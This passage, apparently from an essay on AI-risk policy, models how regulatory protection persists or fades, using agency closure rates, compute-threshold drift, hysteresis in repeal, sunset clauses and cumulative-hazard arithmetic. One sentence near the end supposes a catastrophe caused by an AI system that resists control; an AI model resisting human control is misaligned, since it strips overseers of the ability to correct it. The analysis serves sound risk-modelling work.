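In the raw data, the death rate starts low and peaks at about five years. Statistical models put the peak between five and twelve years, and Carpenter and Lewis give twelve as their best estimate. The early rise is uncertain, because when the analysis estimates each year separately, the difference between the first and fifth years is significant only at the 10 percent level. The later decline is also uneven, since the rates in years 17 to 19 are statistically indistinguishable from the rate in year five.

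Berry and Howell similarly found that programmes become harder to alter once they have survived for about a decade. They attribute this partly to the interest groups and officials who have had time to gather around a programme. A programme is therefore more vulnerable in its first ten years, when the public attention that created it is also fading.

Politics also affects survival. Lewis found that an agency's death rate rises by about 67 percent when the president is from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It rises by 236 percent when control of both Congress and the presidency passes from one party to the other. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) likewise found in *After Enactment* that Congress is most likely to cut, transform or end programmes when its partisan make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that enacted them. Carpenter and Lewis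 found that closures were less common when the budget deficit was high, contrary to the usual view that governments close agencies to save money. They attribute this to the short-term cost of closing an agency.

According to Lewis, agencies with a basis in statute were about half as likely to close as those the executive branch had created alone, because closing them normally requires legislation. A modeller could therefore give an AI testing office a longer half-life if Congress voted to create it.

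A crisis can also end agencies. Lewis found that agencies' death rate was more than twice as high in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government to fight. After many American lenders failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which had supervised them. Supervision continued because Congress divided the board's duties among two new bodies and an existing one.

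Lewis reports that some of an agency's work usually continues after the agency closes. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. His count of closed agencies, which Carpenter and Lewis reused, includes those that changed their name, location and function while some of their work continued, so the 19-year half-life understates how long the government keeps doing the work. If three in four closures moved the work elsewhere (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), the work would disappear at 0.9 percent a year, with a half-life of about 77 years.

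Some government functions end. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in the mid-1990s and dropped most of its work. It also closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members of Congress on the effects of new technology since 1972. Republicans had resented the office's expansion beyond its original task into subjects such as health care, and they closed it soon after winning control of Congress in the 1994 elections. An advisory body on AI would be open to the same complaint, because AI touches almost every subject Congress deals with.

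More than half of the agencies in these records closed, so a strict ratchet does not fit. Slow decay fits better, with a half-life of roughly two decades that lengthens for agencies that survive. Activity by function comes closer to a ratchet. Peters and Hogwood found a 66 percent rise in activity after an issue's peak decade, but they counted closures as activity, so the rise is not decisive evidence of a ratchet. None of these samples separates agencies created in a crisis from the rest, and all of them cover one country. Agencies created in a crisis might last longer because people remember the crisis and support them, or close sooner because their founders acted hastily.

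### Policy drift in a compute threshold

Policy drift can remove a rule's effect long before anyone repeals it. The EU AI Act, for example, sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train this year could be matched next year by one trained with a third of that or less, which would fall below the threshold.

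Suppose that several developers want to build a model with the same dangerous capability. Some are more efficient than others, so they need different amounts of compute. On the day the rule takes effect, these amounts range from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, with as many developers between 10^25 and 10^26 as between 10^26 and 10^27. The rule covers all of them. If algorithms reduce the requirement by a factor g each year, the whole range moves down, and the share of these models still above the threshold after t years is

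1 − t × log₁₀(g) / 2,

until it reaches zero. The 2 is the width of the range in powers of ten.

| Years after the rule takes effect | Share covered, g = 3 | Share covered, g = 10 | Share covered, g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 76% | 50% | 11% |
| 2 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The rule stops covering this capability after a little more than four years at the slowest rate and after less than fourteen months at the fastest. This kind of decline is linear and reaches zero, so it has no fixed half-life. If the rule reduces the hazard from covered models by 40 percent, then at the slowest rate its protection against this capability falls to 30 percent after one year and 11 percent after three.

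Almost all of the loss comes from drift rather than repeal. If the office that enforces the threshold closes at the same rate as federal agencies, it has a 90 percent chance of still existing after three years, which lowers expected coverage only from 28 to 25 percent. A survey of which AI laws remain in force would therefore miss most of the change.

Legislators can counter drift by revising the threshold. If they restored full coverage every three years, average coverage would be 64 percent at the slowest rate and 33 percent at the middle one. An agency with the power to lower the threshold could act more often than a legislature, and the agency's survival would then matter more than that of the original threshold.

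The example concerns a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, which remains dangerous however old the model is. Drift matters less if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced models, because developers keep spending more on those and most stay above the threshold. A modeller therefore has to decide which danger the hazard rate represents before choosing a path for P(t).

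### Durable rules that protect nobody

The same forces preserve both useful and useless rules. In one of the 2025 symposium papers, Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March argue that the US government kept funding Covid-19 vaccines after the emergency ended and public use had fallen sharply, because the partnerships between agencies and manufacturers persisted. Whether that spending was wasteful depends on how much protection the vaccines still gave.

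A compute threshold could end up in the same position. After a few years, it might miss small AI models that can help a criminal and still require tests of a large one that forecasts the weather. Developers that had already built test facilities would have a reason to defend it, and so would testing companies. Politicians might not notice the problem. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, they close an agency after visible failures, but a threshold that misses a dangerous AI model produces no visible failure until somebody misuses the AI model.

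A lasting rule can also increase danger. Suppose that, after criminals steal a powerful model, a legislature bans developers from giving outsiders detailed access to their systems. The ban might prevent another theft, but it would also stop independent researchers from finding faults. If the faults later became the greater threat, the ban would raise the hazard rate, and P(t) would be negative. The ratchet formula excludes this case because it assumes that the highest level of protection reached so far always persists, but legislatures and agencies can also preserve rules that don't protect.

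## Rules that are adopted and repealed at different levels of concern

Hysteresis can explain how a law outlasts the concern that produced it by decades.

### A switch with two levels

The simplest model of hysteresis is a switch. *Preisach Attention* (2026), a machine-learning paper, defines it in a form that physicists first used for magnets. For a policy, let C be the current level of concern, U the upper level and L the lower level. The rule is

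- in force if C is at or above U,
- not in force if C is at or below L,
- otherwise in whatever state it was in before.

Mayergoyz and Korman (2021), in *Economic Hysteresis and Its Mathematical Modeling*, call the gap between the repeal level L and the adoption level U a "band-of-inactivity". If L equals U, there is no gap, and the rule is in force whenever concern is above that level. If L is zero and concern fades without reaching zero, the rule is never repealed, which makes it a ratchet.

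Suppose an incident raises concern to 10, and concern then halves every year. If legislators adopt a rule when concern reaches 8 and repeal it when concern falls to a lower level L, the rule lasts log₂(10 / L) years, so halving L adds one year.

| Lower level | Rule lasts after one incident | Share of time in force, incident every 2 years | Share of time in force, incident every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
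| 8 | 0.3 years | 16% | 6% |
| 4 | 1.3 years | 66% | 26% |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 100% | 46% |
| 1 | 3.3 years | 100% | 66% |
| 0 | no end | 100% | 100% |

If an incident happens every two years, a rule that ends when concern falls to 2 is always in force, because concern has only fallen to 2.5 when the next incident comes. If incidents come at random but average one every two years, some gaps are long enough for the rule to lapse, and it is in force 69 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a rule that ends at 8.

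All the durations are proportional to the half-life of concern. If concern halves every five years, which is within the range of the flood data, the rule that ends when concern falls to 2 lasts 11.6 years after a single incident. The size of the incident matters less, since doubling peak concern to 20 adds only one half-life. An incident that raises concern only to 5 would not start the rule, but would prolong it if it were already in force.

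The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020) simulated the same switch for Great Britain. Social distancing and school closures started when weekly intensive-care cases passed an "on" level and ended when cases fell below an "off" level. With levels of 100 and 50, the measures were in force about two-thirds of the time. Lower "off" levels reduced deaths. In one set of runs with an "on" level of 400, about 39,000 people died over two years if the measures ended at a quarter of that level, and 51,000 if they ended at three-quarters. Unlike in the table above, the "off" level did not affect the share of time the measures were in force.

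The measures affect the number of cases. Suppose that cases halve every two weeks with the measures and double every week without them. If the measures start at 100 cases and end at 50, they last two weeks and return after one. If they end at 25 cases, they last four weeks and return after two. Either way, they are in force two-thirds of the time. A modeller of AI risk therefore has to decide whether incidents arrive regardless of the rules or whether the rules prevent them. If a rule works so well that incidents stop, concern may fall far enough for the rule to be repealed.

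Most countries would have several rules, each adopted and repealed at its own levels of concern. Mayergoyz and Korman describe a model, named after the physicist Preisach, that adds up many switches, each of which turns on and off at its own levels. For example, an AI incident that raises concern to 10 might lead to a cap on computing power that is repealed when concern falls to 6, a testing requirement that is repealed at 2, and a duty to report incidents that is repealed at 0.5. If each rule cuts the hazard by 10 percentage points and concern halves every year, total protection is 30 percent for the first nine months, 20 percent until year 2.3, and 10 percent until year 4.3. An observer could easily mistake these steps for smooth decay. If the reporting duty were never repealed, the steps would look like decay to a floor.

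The levels of concern at which a law is adopted and repealed are hard to measure. According to Mayergoyz and Korman, physicists find the weights in such a model through controlled experiments, which economists cannot run on an economy. The repeal level is especially hard to observe, because a law still in force shows only that concern has not yet fallen far enough to end it. The model also assumes that only the past peaks and troughs of concern matter, not how long each lasted. This is doubtful for laws, which become harder to repeal as they age.

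### Why the two levels differ

One reason for the gap is that starting and stopping both cost money that can't be recovered. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed this for a company deciding whether to enter a market. The price at which it enters is higher than its running cost plus the interest on its entry cost, and the price at which it leaves is lower than its running cost minus the interest on its exit cost. He found substantial hysteresis even when these sunk costs were small.

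A government office for testing AI models poses the same problem. Suppose it costs $100 million to set up, $20 million a year to run and $40 million to close, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Without uncertainty, the office is worth opening if its benefits exceed $25 million a year, and worth closing if they fall below $18 million.

Uncertainty widens the gap because waiting has value. Suppose the benefit is 26 million dollars this year and next year will change permanently to either 36 or 16 million, with equal chances. Opening the office now has an expected value of 47 million dollars. Waiting a year is worth 112 million, because the government avoids paying to open and then close an office that turns out not to be worth running. In this calculation, the year of protection lost by waiting is worth only 6 million dollars after running costs. If a catastrophe could happen during that year,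 the loss might be far larger and, like the money spent on the office, could not be recovered.

*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, an economics paper on the same kind of decision, reports that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs rise. The effect of greater volatility on the gap depends on the process that generates the uncertainty.

Uncertainty about who will gain can also separate the levels of concern at which a rule is adopted and repealed, even without sunk costs. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) describes an economy where a reform would help industries that employ 40 percent of people and hurt those that employ the other 60 percent. A third of the workers in the shrinking industries would move to the growing ones and gain, so 60 percent of people would gain 0.2 each and 40 percent would lose 0.2 each.

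The workers in the shrinking industries do not know which third of them will gain. Each expects to lose 0.067 on average, so these workers, who are 60 percent of voters, vote against a reform that would benefit 60 percent of voters. Suppose that concern about some danger adds the same benefit, c, to the reform for everyone. Voters adopt the reform once c exceeds 0.067. After that, the winners know who they are and would vote to keep it even if c fell back to zero.

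Fernandez and Rodrik cite trade reforms that authoritarian governments imposed in South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Business opposed the reforms at first but later defended them. A 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform* adds that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it.

Uncertainty can also produce the reverse pattern. In a second example from Fernandez and Rodrik, everyone expects to gain slightly from a reform, but after it passes, 70 percent discover that they have lost by it. With c added as before, voters would adopt this reform even with no concern, but would then repeal it unless c exceeded 0.067. A rule can therefore need more concern to survive than to pass, particularly if its costs are hard to foresee.

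Legislative procedure adds another gap, because both adopting and repealing a law require broad agreement. Suppose 100 senators differ in how easily they worry, so that 40 support a rule when concern is 40 and 60 support it when concern is 60. If every bill needs 60 votes, as most bills in the US Senate do in practice, the rule passes when concern reaches 60 and is repealed only when concern falls to 40, where 60 senators oppose it. If a president who supports the rule vetoes its repeal, overriding the veto takes 67 votes, and the lower level drops to 33. With simple majorities and no veto, both levels would be 50.

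Congress finds it unusually difficult to repeal laws. *Undoing Past Policies*, by Ragusa, reports a study in which he and Nate Birkhead sorted every bill introduced over 60 years into five types. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Ragusa gives three reasons. A new law can include something for everyone whose vote is needed, whereas a repeal offers a choice between the law and what came before it. The party that passed the law does not want to give its rivals a victory, and groups that benefit from the law defend it. For example, virtually all Republicans voted against the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, but 18 House Republicans later asked the Speaker not to repeal its energy tax credits "prematurely". Congress cut back many of the credits anyway in 2025.

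Ragusa found that statutes, like the programmes Berry and Howell studied, are much less likely to be repealed after their first ten years. In a model, L should therefore fall as a rule ages. Ragusa also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. Repeals are most likely when a party is united and has just won power after a long time in opposition, so a calm period may make repeal possible without causing it. The Republicans were in this position in 1994, and their majorities later repealed the Glass-Steagall Act, a banking law from the 1930s.

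### How many people have to agree

The legal form of a measure determines who can end it.

| Measure | Who must agree to end it | Who must agree to bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The president | The president |
| US federal agency rule | The agency, or Congress and the president soon after it is issued | The agency, or Congress and the president if they struck it down |
| US statute | The House, the Senate and the president | The same three |
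| US statute with a sunset clause | Nobody, because it ends by default | The same three |
| Company pledge | The company's leaders | The company's leaders |

If each person or body whose agreement is needed has a 30 percent chance of favouring repeal in any year, an executive order, which needs one agreement, has a half-life of about two years. A statute that needs three independent agreements has a 2.7 percent chance of repeal each year and a half-life of about 25 years. In practice the agreements are not independent, because one party often controls all three institutions, so the real advantage of a statute is smaller.

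With a single order on 20 January 2025, President Trump rescinded 78 of his predecessor's orders and memoranda (Ballotpedia, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). But according to Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders*, the average annual rate of reversal was only 7.8 percent after the presidency changed parties and 7.1 percent when it did not, perhaps because most orders are routine. Orders on contested subjects are more likely to be reversed. Since the 1980s, Republican presidents have repeatedly banned US aid to foreign groups that provide or promote abortions, and Democratic presidents have repeatedly lifted the ban. These reversals followed changes in the president's party and did not require a change in public concern.

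Revoking an order may not undo its effects. A president who lets a company publish a powerful AI model can later withdraw the permission, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A company can usually drop a pledge without outside approval, although it may lose the trust of customers or staff. It may do so because a competitor has moved ahead, even if its leaders are as worried about the danger as before. Joint pledges are more fragile if each company stays only as long as the others do. If five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of leaving each year, the chance that all five remain is 59 percent after one year and 21 percent after three. A pledge lasts longer if it is part of a contract that the company cannot end alone.

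### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless its supporters assemble the votes to renew it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until its opponents assemble the votes to repeal it. In the example of the 100 senators, an ordinary law that passed at a concern of 60 survives until concern falls to 40. If the law has a five-year sunset clause, it ends after five years unless concern is at 60 or above. The clause removes the gap between the adoption and repeal levels, but only on the renewal date.

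The main argument for sunset clauses is that legislators know more when a law expires than when they passed it. This matters particularly for AI, because a threshold for computing power can stop covering dangerous models within a few years. A renewal date forces legislators to review the rule, and they can update it. A sunset clause may also win votes from people who fear being stuck with a mistake. If it persuades ten more senators, the law passes at a concern of 50, so an incident that raises concern to only 55 produces a temporary law instead of none.

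The case against temporary rules is that they may end because people have lost interest, even if the danger has grown. Opponents also need only block a renewal bill, which is easier than passing a repeal. The shorter the period, the less reason companies have to build test facilities or train staff. Fernandez and Rodrik similarly argue that voters may reject a temporary reform they would accept if it were permanent, because it isn't worth paying to adapt to. Temporary rules may therefore have fewer defenders when they come up for renewal.

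Congress has let some laws with sunset clauses expire and renewed others. It let its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004, but it renewed several surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001 more than once before they lapsed in 2020. Two cases are too few to estimate a renewal rate, and these two differ in too many ways to show what decides renewal.

Flood insurance policies end unless their owners renew them. Survival figures for policies from 2001 imply that owners renewed about 77 percent a year between years one and four, and 88 percent a year between years four and eight. These rates may not apply to laws that expire by default, because legislators, unlike homeowners, have to agree with one another to renew.

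A sunset clause does not have to shorten a law's life much. At their closure rate, about 83 percent of American federal agencies survive any given five years. A law with a five-year sunset clause would last as long as the agencies do if legislators renewed it 83 percent of the time and never repealed it between renewals. If they renewed it 77 percent of the time, its half-life would be 13 years, compared with 19 for the agencies.

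### When the gap works against regulation

Hysteresis can also keep rules from returning. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that voters who try a reform learn whether they gain from it and may reverse it, while those who reject it learn nothing new and go on rejecting it however often they vote. A rule can therefore stay absent because nobody has seen what it would do.

American law sometimes explicitly restricts an agency from readopting a rule that has been struck down. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can strike down a new agency rule with a resolution that the president signs. The agency then may not issue a rule "in substantially the same form" (Hart-Curran, 2026, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*), and courts may not review actions under the Act. The agency can reissue the rule only if a later law specifically authorises it, according to *FAQs on the Congressional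 Review Act* by GAO, Congress's auditor.

A simple majority of the Senate can pass the resolution, but a law to restore the rule normally needs 60 votes. In the example of the 100 senators, Congress could strike down an AI testing rule once concern fell below 50, if the president agreed, but could restore it only once concern reached 60. Before the resolution, the agency could have issued the rule once concern was high enough to persuade its head, perhaps at 30.

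Congress used this power once before 2017 and 16 times in 2017, according to Hart-Curran. Ballotpedia's *Uses of the Congressional Review Act under the Trump administration* reports three more uses in June 2021 and another 22 in President Trump's second term by 11 December 2025, for a total of 42. By January 2021, agencies had reissued two of the 17 rules struck down by then, one from the Department of Labor and one from the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress*. Most of the others had probably also lost their supporters in government, because the president who signed 16 of the 17 resolutions was still in office. The low number therefore doesn't show how strongly the ban restrains an agency that wants to reissue a rule.

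Repealing a rule can raise the level of concern needed to adopt it again, even if no law bans its return. If the government closes a testing office, its staff find other jobs and its equipment goes out of date, so reopening it means paying the set-up cost again. Companies may also have built products that the old rule would have prohibited, and they would lobby against its return.

The effect on a model can be large. In the first example, a rule was adopted when concern reached 8 and repealed when it fell to 2. Incidents that raised concern to 10 every two years kept the rule in force throughout. If one longer calm ends the rule and readopting it then requires a concern of 12, incidents of the same size every two years will not restore it. An incident would have to raise concern to a level at least a fifth higher than before.

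## How much the assumption changes cumulative risk

Suppose that, without any measures, the hazard rate is a constant 2 percent a year (λ₀ = 0.02). An incident happens today, and the response to it immediately halves the hazard (P₀ = 0.5). If the response decays, its half-life T is three years, which is within the range of the flood data. These illustrative inputs serve to compare the forms of response and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

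Cumulative hazard is easier to calculate with a decay rate than with a half-life. For a half-life of T years, the rate is k = ln 2 / T, so a half-life of three years gives 0.231 per year. Protection is then P(t) = P₀ × e^(−kt), the same curve as before.

### One incident

With a decaying response, the cumulative hazard after t years is

H(t) = λ₀ × [t − P₀ × (1 − e^(−kt)) / k].

With a ratchet, it is

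H(t) = λ₀ × (1 − P₀) × t.

Without a response, the cumulative hazard H is λ₀ × t, which is 0.2 after ten years. The decaying response lowers it by 0.039 and the ratchet lowers it by 0.1. Converting each H into a probability gives the cumulative risk.

| Response to one incident | Risk in 10 years | Risk in 30 years | Risk in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Decay, half-life 3 years | 15% | 43% | 86% |
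| Decay to a floor of 10% protection | 14% | 40% | 83% |
| Hysteresis, rule ends after 11.6 years | 10% | 38% | 85% |
| Ratchet | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The hysteresis row uses the earlier example of a rule that ends when concern, which halves every five years, has fallen from 10 to 2. For the first ten years nobody could distinguish that rule from a ratchet, but over a century it lowers cumulative risk only slightly compared with no response.

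As the horizon grows, the cumulative hazard removed by the decaying response rises toward a limit of λ₀ × P₀ / k, or 0.043. A response that stayed at full strength would remove the same amount in 1/k years, which is 4.3 years here and 1.44 half-lives in general. A modeller can therefore replace any response that fades at a constant rate with one that holds at full strength for 1.44 half-lives and then stops, and get the same total over a long horizon. Removing 0.043 of cumulative hazard multiplies the chance of avoiding the catastrophe by 1.044, for example raising it from 13.5 to 14.1 percent over a century. The decaying response lowers the risk most, by 3.3 percentage points, at a horizon of about eleven years.

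A floor changes this because it keeps removing hazard. In the table, the floor removes 0.002 a year indefinitely, while the fading part removes at most 0.035 in total, so the floor has contributed more after about 17 years. The same arithmetic applies to a choice between a severe measure that fades and a mild one that lasts. A near-ban that cuts the hazard by 90 percent and then decays with a half-life of three years removes 0.078 in total. A permanent rule that cuts the hazard by only 10 percent removes more than that after 39 years.

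### How long the horizon is, measured in half-lives

The share of the ratchet's benefit that a decaying response delivers is

(1 − e^(−kt)) / (kt),

where the benefit is the cumulative hazard removed. Neither the size of the hazard nor the strength of the response appears in this formula. The share depends only on how many half-lives fit into the horizon.

| Horizon, in half-lives | Share of the ratchet's benefit |
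|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 14% |

A modeller who treats a fading response as permanent makes only a modest error when adding up risk over half a half-life, but overstates the benefit sevenfold over ten half-lives.

American federal agencies had a half-life of about 19 years. If protection lasted as long as those agencies, the risk in the example would be 11 percent after ten years, 34 percent after thirty and 82 percent after a hundred. The risk would be close to the ratchet result at ten years, roughly halfway between the ratchet and no-response results at thirty, and close to the no-response result at a hundred. Agency survival overstates how long protection lasts, because an agency can survive while drift reduces what its rules achieve.

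The size of the differences in percentage points depends on the hazard level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world whose present hazard is about 0.1 percent a year, a figure they take from the climate economist Nicholas Stern. At that rate, the risk over a century is 9.5 percent without a response, 9.3 percent with the decaying response and 4.9 percent with the ratchet. The ratchet nearly halves the risk, but this is a reduction of less than 5 points. The reduction in points also shrinks at very high hazards, because catastrophe becomes likely even at half the hazard. Permanently halving the hazard lowers the risk by the most points, 25, when the risk would otherwise be 75 percent.

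A modeller who does not know which form applies should average the risks, not the half-lives. If a ratchet and a three-year half-life are equally likely, the average risk over a century is 75 percent. A compromise half-life of 19 years gives 82 percent, because protection with any constant half-life eventually disappears, whereas averaging the risks keeps the even chance that the policy is a ratchet and still halves the hazard after a hundred years.

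### When the danger comes

Few people who worry about AI expect the hazard to be constant. In general, the hazard that a response removes is the sum over time of λ₀(t) × P(t), so the same level of protection removes more hazard when the danger is greater. If protection has a half-life of three years and the danger peaks after six, only a quarter of the original protection remains at the peak.

If all the hazard of the thirty years falls in two consecutive years, at 0.3 a year, it still adds up to 0.6, and the risk without a response is still 45 percent. Decay lowers the risk to 30 percent if those two years begin on the day of the response, but only to 41 percent if they begin five years later. A ratchet lowers it to 26 percent in both cases.

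Several models of AI development concentrate the danger in a short takeoff. They use the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes these numbers as judgements, not estimates, and they are illustrative here too. Suppose the hazard is constant and a response halves it on the first day of the takeoff. A permanent response (a ratchet) lowers the risk from 75 to 50 percent, and one that decays with a three-year half-life lowers it to 55 percent. The takeoff lasts only half of that half-life, so the decaying response achieves about 85 percent of the ratchet's reduction in cumulative hazard.

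The hazard may not be constant even over 18 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long limits on AI can hold, places three quarters of the hazard in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff, when the systems are most capable. If the hazard is otherwise constant, decay keeps 76 percent of the ratchet's benefit, and the risk is 58 percent. Decay loses more of the benefit when the hazard comes late, but the takeoff is short enough that the choice between decay and a ratchet still matters less than whether a response happens.

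This conclusion depends on the response starting when the danger does, but a warning shot from a weaker system might come years earlier. With the same late hazard, a fading response that begins three years before the takeoff lowers the risk from 75 to 67 percent, and one that begins six years before lowers it to 71 percent. The ratchet still lowers it to 50 percent in both cases. So for anyone who expects a short takeoff, the time between the warning and the takeoff matters more than the length of the takeoff.

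Some protection may not fade in this way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how developers divide computing power. In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, and adding ln 2 to the stock halves the hazard at every later date. This is the ratchet in the example, with P₀ = 0.5. A ratchet is a more plausible assumption for knowledge than for a law, because knowledge can't be repealed, but a method that makes today's models safer may not work on their successors.

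If the danger keeps growing, the limit of 0.043 no longer holds. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.02 a year and doubles every three years, while protection halves every three years. The two changes cancel, so the response removes 0.01 of hazard every year indefinitely. But by the fifteenth year the hazard without a response is 0.64 a year, and the response removes less than a sixtieth of it.

### Repeated incidents

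One incident may be too few to assume, so suppose that incidents happen at random at an average rate of μ = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. For now, assume that measures do not affect this rate. Each incident leads to a new measure that halves the remaining hazard, so two measures that have not yet decayed cut the hazard to a quarter.

In any short interval ds before time t, the chance of an incident is μ ds. The measure it produces cuts the hazard at time t by P₀ × e^(−k(t − s)). On average, the interval therefore multiplies the hazard by 1 − μ × P₀ × e^(−k(t − s)) ds. Multiplying these factors over all intervals gives the expected fraction of the hazard that remains:

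e^(−μ × P₀ × (1 − e^(−kt)) / k).

With decay, the fraction of the initial hazard that remains falls from 1 to 0.34, where old measures fade as fast as new ones arrive. The hazard then stays near 0.68 percent a year. With a ratchet, the fraction is e^(−μ × P₀ × t), or e^(−0.25t), which falls to zero. The total hazard over all future time is λ₀ / (μ × P₀), or only 0.08.

A simpler calculation gives the same 0.08. The first incident takes two years on average, and a hazard of 2 percent a year over that time contributes 0.04. The next two years at 1 percent contribute 0.02, the two after that contribute 0.01, and so on. Half of the total hazard therefore comes before the first incident, and so before any policy response.

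Under this assumption, the form of the response matters much more than it did after a single incident, but a large part of the difference comes from assuming that each new measure halves the remaining hazard. Under the strict ratchet defined earlier, a second incident raises protection only if it is worse than the first. The table therefore includes a version in which each incident restores protection to 50 percent but never raises it higher.

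| What an incident does | Form | Risk in 10 years | Risk in 30 years | Risk in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No response | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Adds a new measure | Decay | 10% | 22% | 51% |
| Adds a new measure | Ratchet | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Restores protection to 50% | Decay | 13% | 33% | 73% |
| Restores protection to 50% | Ratchet | 11% | 27% | 64% |

All the figures that include a policy response are upper limits, because they are calculated from the average hazard over all possible sequences of incidents. The error can be very small. For the ratchet that adds measures, the exact long-run risk is 7.6 percent and the upper limit is 7.7 percent.

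If incidents only restore protection, the ratchet's advantage over a century shrinks from 43 percentage points to 9. Frequent incidents keep renewing the fading response, so it averages 34 percent protection, compared with the ratchet's 50. A rule with hysteresis that halves the hazard while in force and ends 2.3 years after the latest incident, as in one of the earlier examples, also averages about 34 percent protection, and its risks round to the same 13, 33 and 73 percent as the fading response's. In a model like this, two responses with quite different shapes give the same risk if they remove the same hazard.

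Which version is more realistic depends on how many effective measures a legislature has left to adopt. After one attack it might require outside testing, and after the next it might require developers to secure their models against theft. The effects of these measures could plausibly accumulate. But the average number of incidents in twenty years is ten, and ten measures that each halve the hazard would cut it by a factor of 1,024. A legislature would probably use its strongest measures early, and later ones would overlap with them. The 8 percent figure is best read as the lowest risk a ratchet could produce, and the 64 percent figure as the risk if responses after the first don't reduce the hazard any further.

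### When the total hazard stays finite

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that survival over an unlimited future is possible if and only if the total hazard is finite. Statisticians who study lifetimes use the same condition. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) describes the "cure fraction", the share of a population that never experiences the event, which exists only if the cumulative hazard is finite.

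A yearly chance of survival that keeps improving can meet the condition. *Survival Strategies* (2008), an essay that also covers data preservation, measures this improvement in "years at risk". If each year's hazard is 60 percent of the previous year's, the chance of surviving forever equals the chance of surviving 2.5 years at the first year's hazard. On the same scale, under the ratchet that adds a measure after every incident, the whole future carries as much risk as four years at the original 2 percent.

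None of the other responses in the tables meets the condition. After one incident, a ratchet leaves the hazard at 1 percent a year for good. A fading response leaves it at 2 percent, and fading responses to repeated incidents leave it at 0.68 percent if their effects add up. In each case, catastrophe is certain given enough time. The risk over the first century still ranges from 51 to 86 percent, so responses that fail the condition can be very different for the people who live through it.

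A falling hazard does not guarantee that the cumulative hazard is finite. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, if the hazard falls in proportion to t^(−κ), the total is finite only if κ is greater than 1, so a hazard that falls like 1/t approaches zero but still adds up to infinity. They also show how growing danger can outweigh improving safety when technology accelerates and safety does not. In their example, technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^a, while policies and tools that improve with time divide it by (1 + t)².

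If the hazard starts at 2 percent a year and a is 0.5, the hazard falls in proportion to (1 + t)^(−1.5), and the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.04. If a is 1.5, the hazard falls to 0.2 percent after 99 years, but the cumulative hazard reaches 0.36 by then and keeps growing without limit. An observer in the first century would see the hazard fall steadily in both cases, and could miss that there is a chance of surviving indefinitely only in the first.

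The ratchet that adds measures has a similar weakness. It halves the hazard about every two years, so if the danger without measures doubles at least that fast, the hazard never falls and its total over time is infinite. The 8 percent figure assumed that this danger never grew.

### When protection makes incidents rarer

The calculations so far assume that incidents come at the same rate whatever measures are in force. That is odd if the measures work, because testing that makes a catastrophe less likely should also prevent some smaller accidents. Politicians would then have fewer occasions to add measures.

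Suppose that measures reduce incidents by the same fraction as they reduce the hazard. Let f be the fraction of the original hazard that remains. Incidents now come at a rate of μ × f a year, and each removes a share P₀ of f. Treating this as a smooth process gives

df/dt = −μ × P₀ × f²,

with the solution f = 1 / (1 + μ × P₀ × t). The hazard now falls like 1/t, and its sum is

H(t) = 0.08 × ln(1 + 0.25t).

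This gives a risk of 10 percent after ten years, 16 percent after thirty and 23 percent after a hundred, compared with 7, 8 and 8 percent when incidents were independent of protection. The risk has no ceiling below 100 percent, but it grows slowly, reaching 36 percent after a thousand years and 50 percent only after about 23,000.

The total no longer converges because the stages never end and each adds the same amount on average. The wait for the first incident averages two years at a hazard of 2 percent a year, which adds 0.04. The hazard then halves, but the next incident takes twice as long to arrive, so that stage also adds 0.04. The smooth formula has an error because it spreads each halving evenly over time. Allowing for the random timing of incidents lowers the estimate for a century from 23 to about 19 percent.

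The ratchet therefore slows down as its measures reduce the accidents that prompt new ones. The finite total risk depended on accidents continuing at the old rate after most of the danger had gone. That could still happen if minor accidents and the catastrophe have different causes, for example if careless users cause the accidents and an AI system that resists control causes the catastrophe. Measures might then make the catastrophe less likely while accidents stayed as frequent as before. The accidents would keep prompting new measures, but measures aimed at careless users might do little to prevent loss of control.

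Feedback of this kind also weakens a fading response, because protection prevents the incidents that would have renewed it. When measures decay and incidents add new ones, the hazard settles near 1.1 percent a year instead of 0.68 percent, and the risk over a century rises from 51 percent to about two-thirds.

For the ratchet, the difference between the two versions matters more over some horizons than others. Over thirty years, cumulative risk is 8 percent in one version and 16 percent in the other, both far below the 45 percent without a response. But the two versions lead to opposite conclusions about whether civilisation can survive indefinitely.

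### Evidence from COVID-19 forecasts

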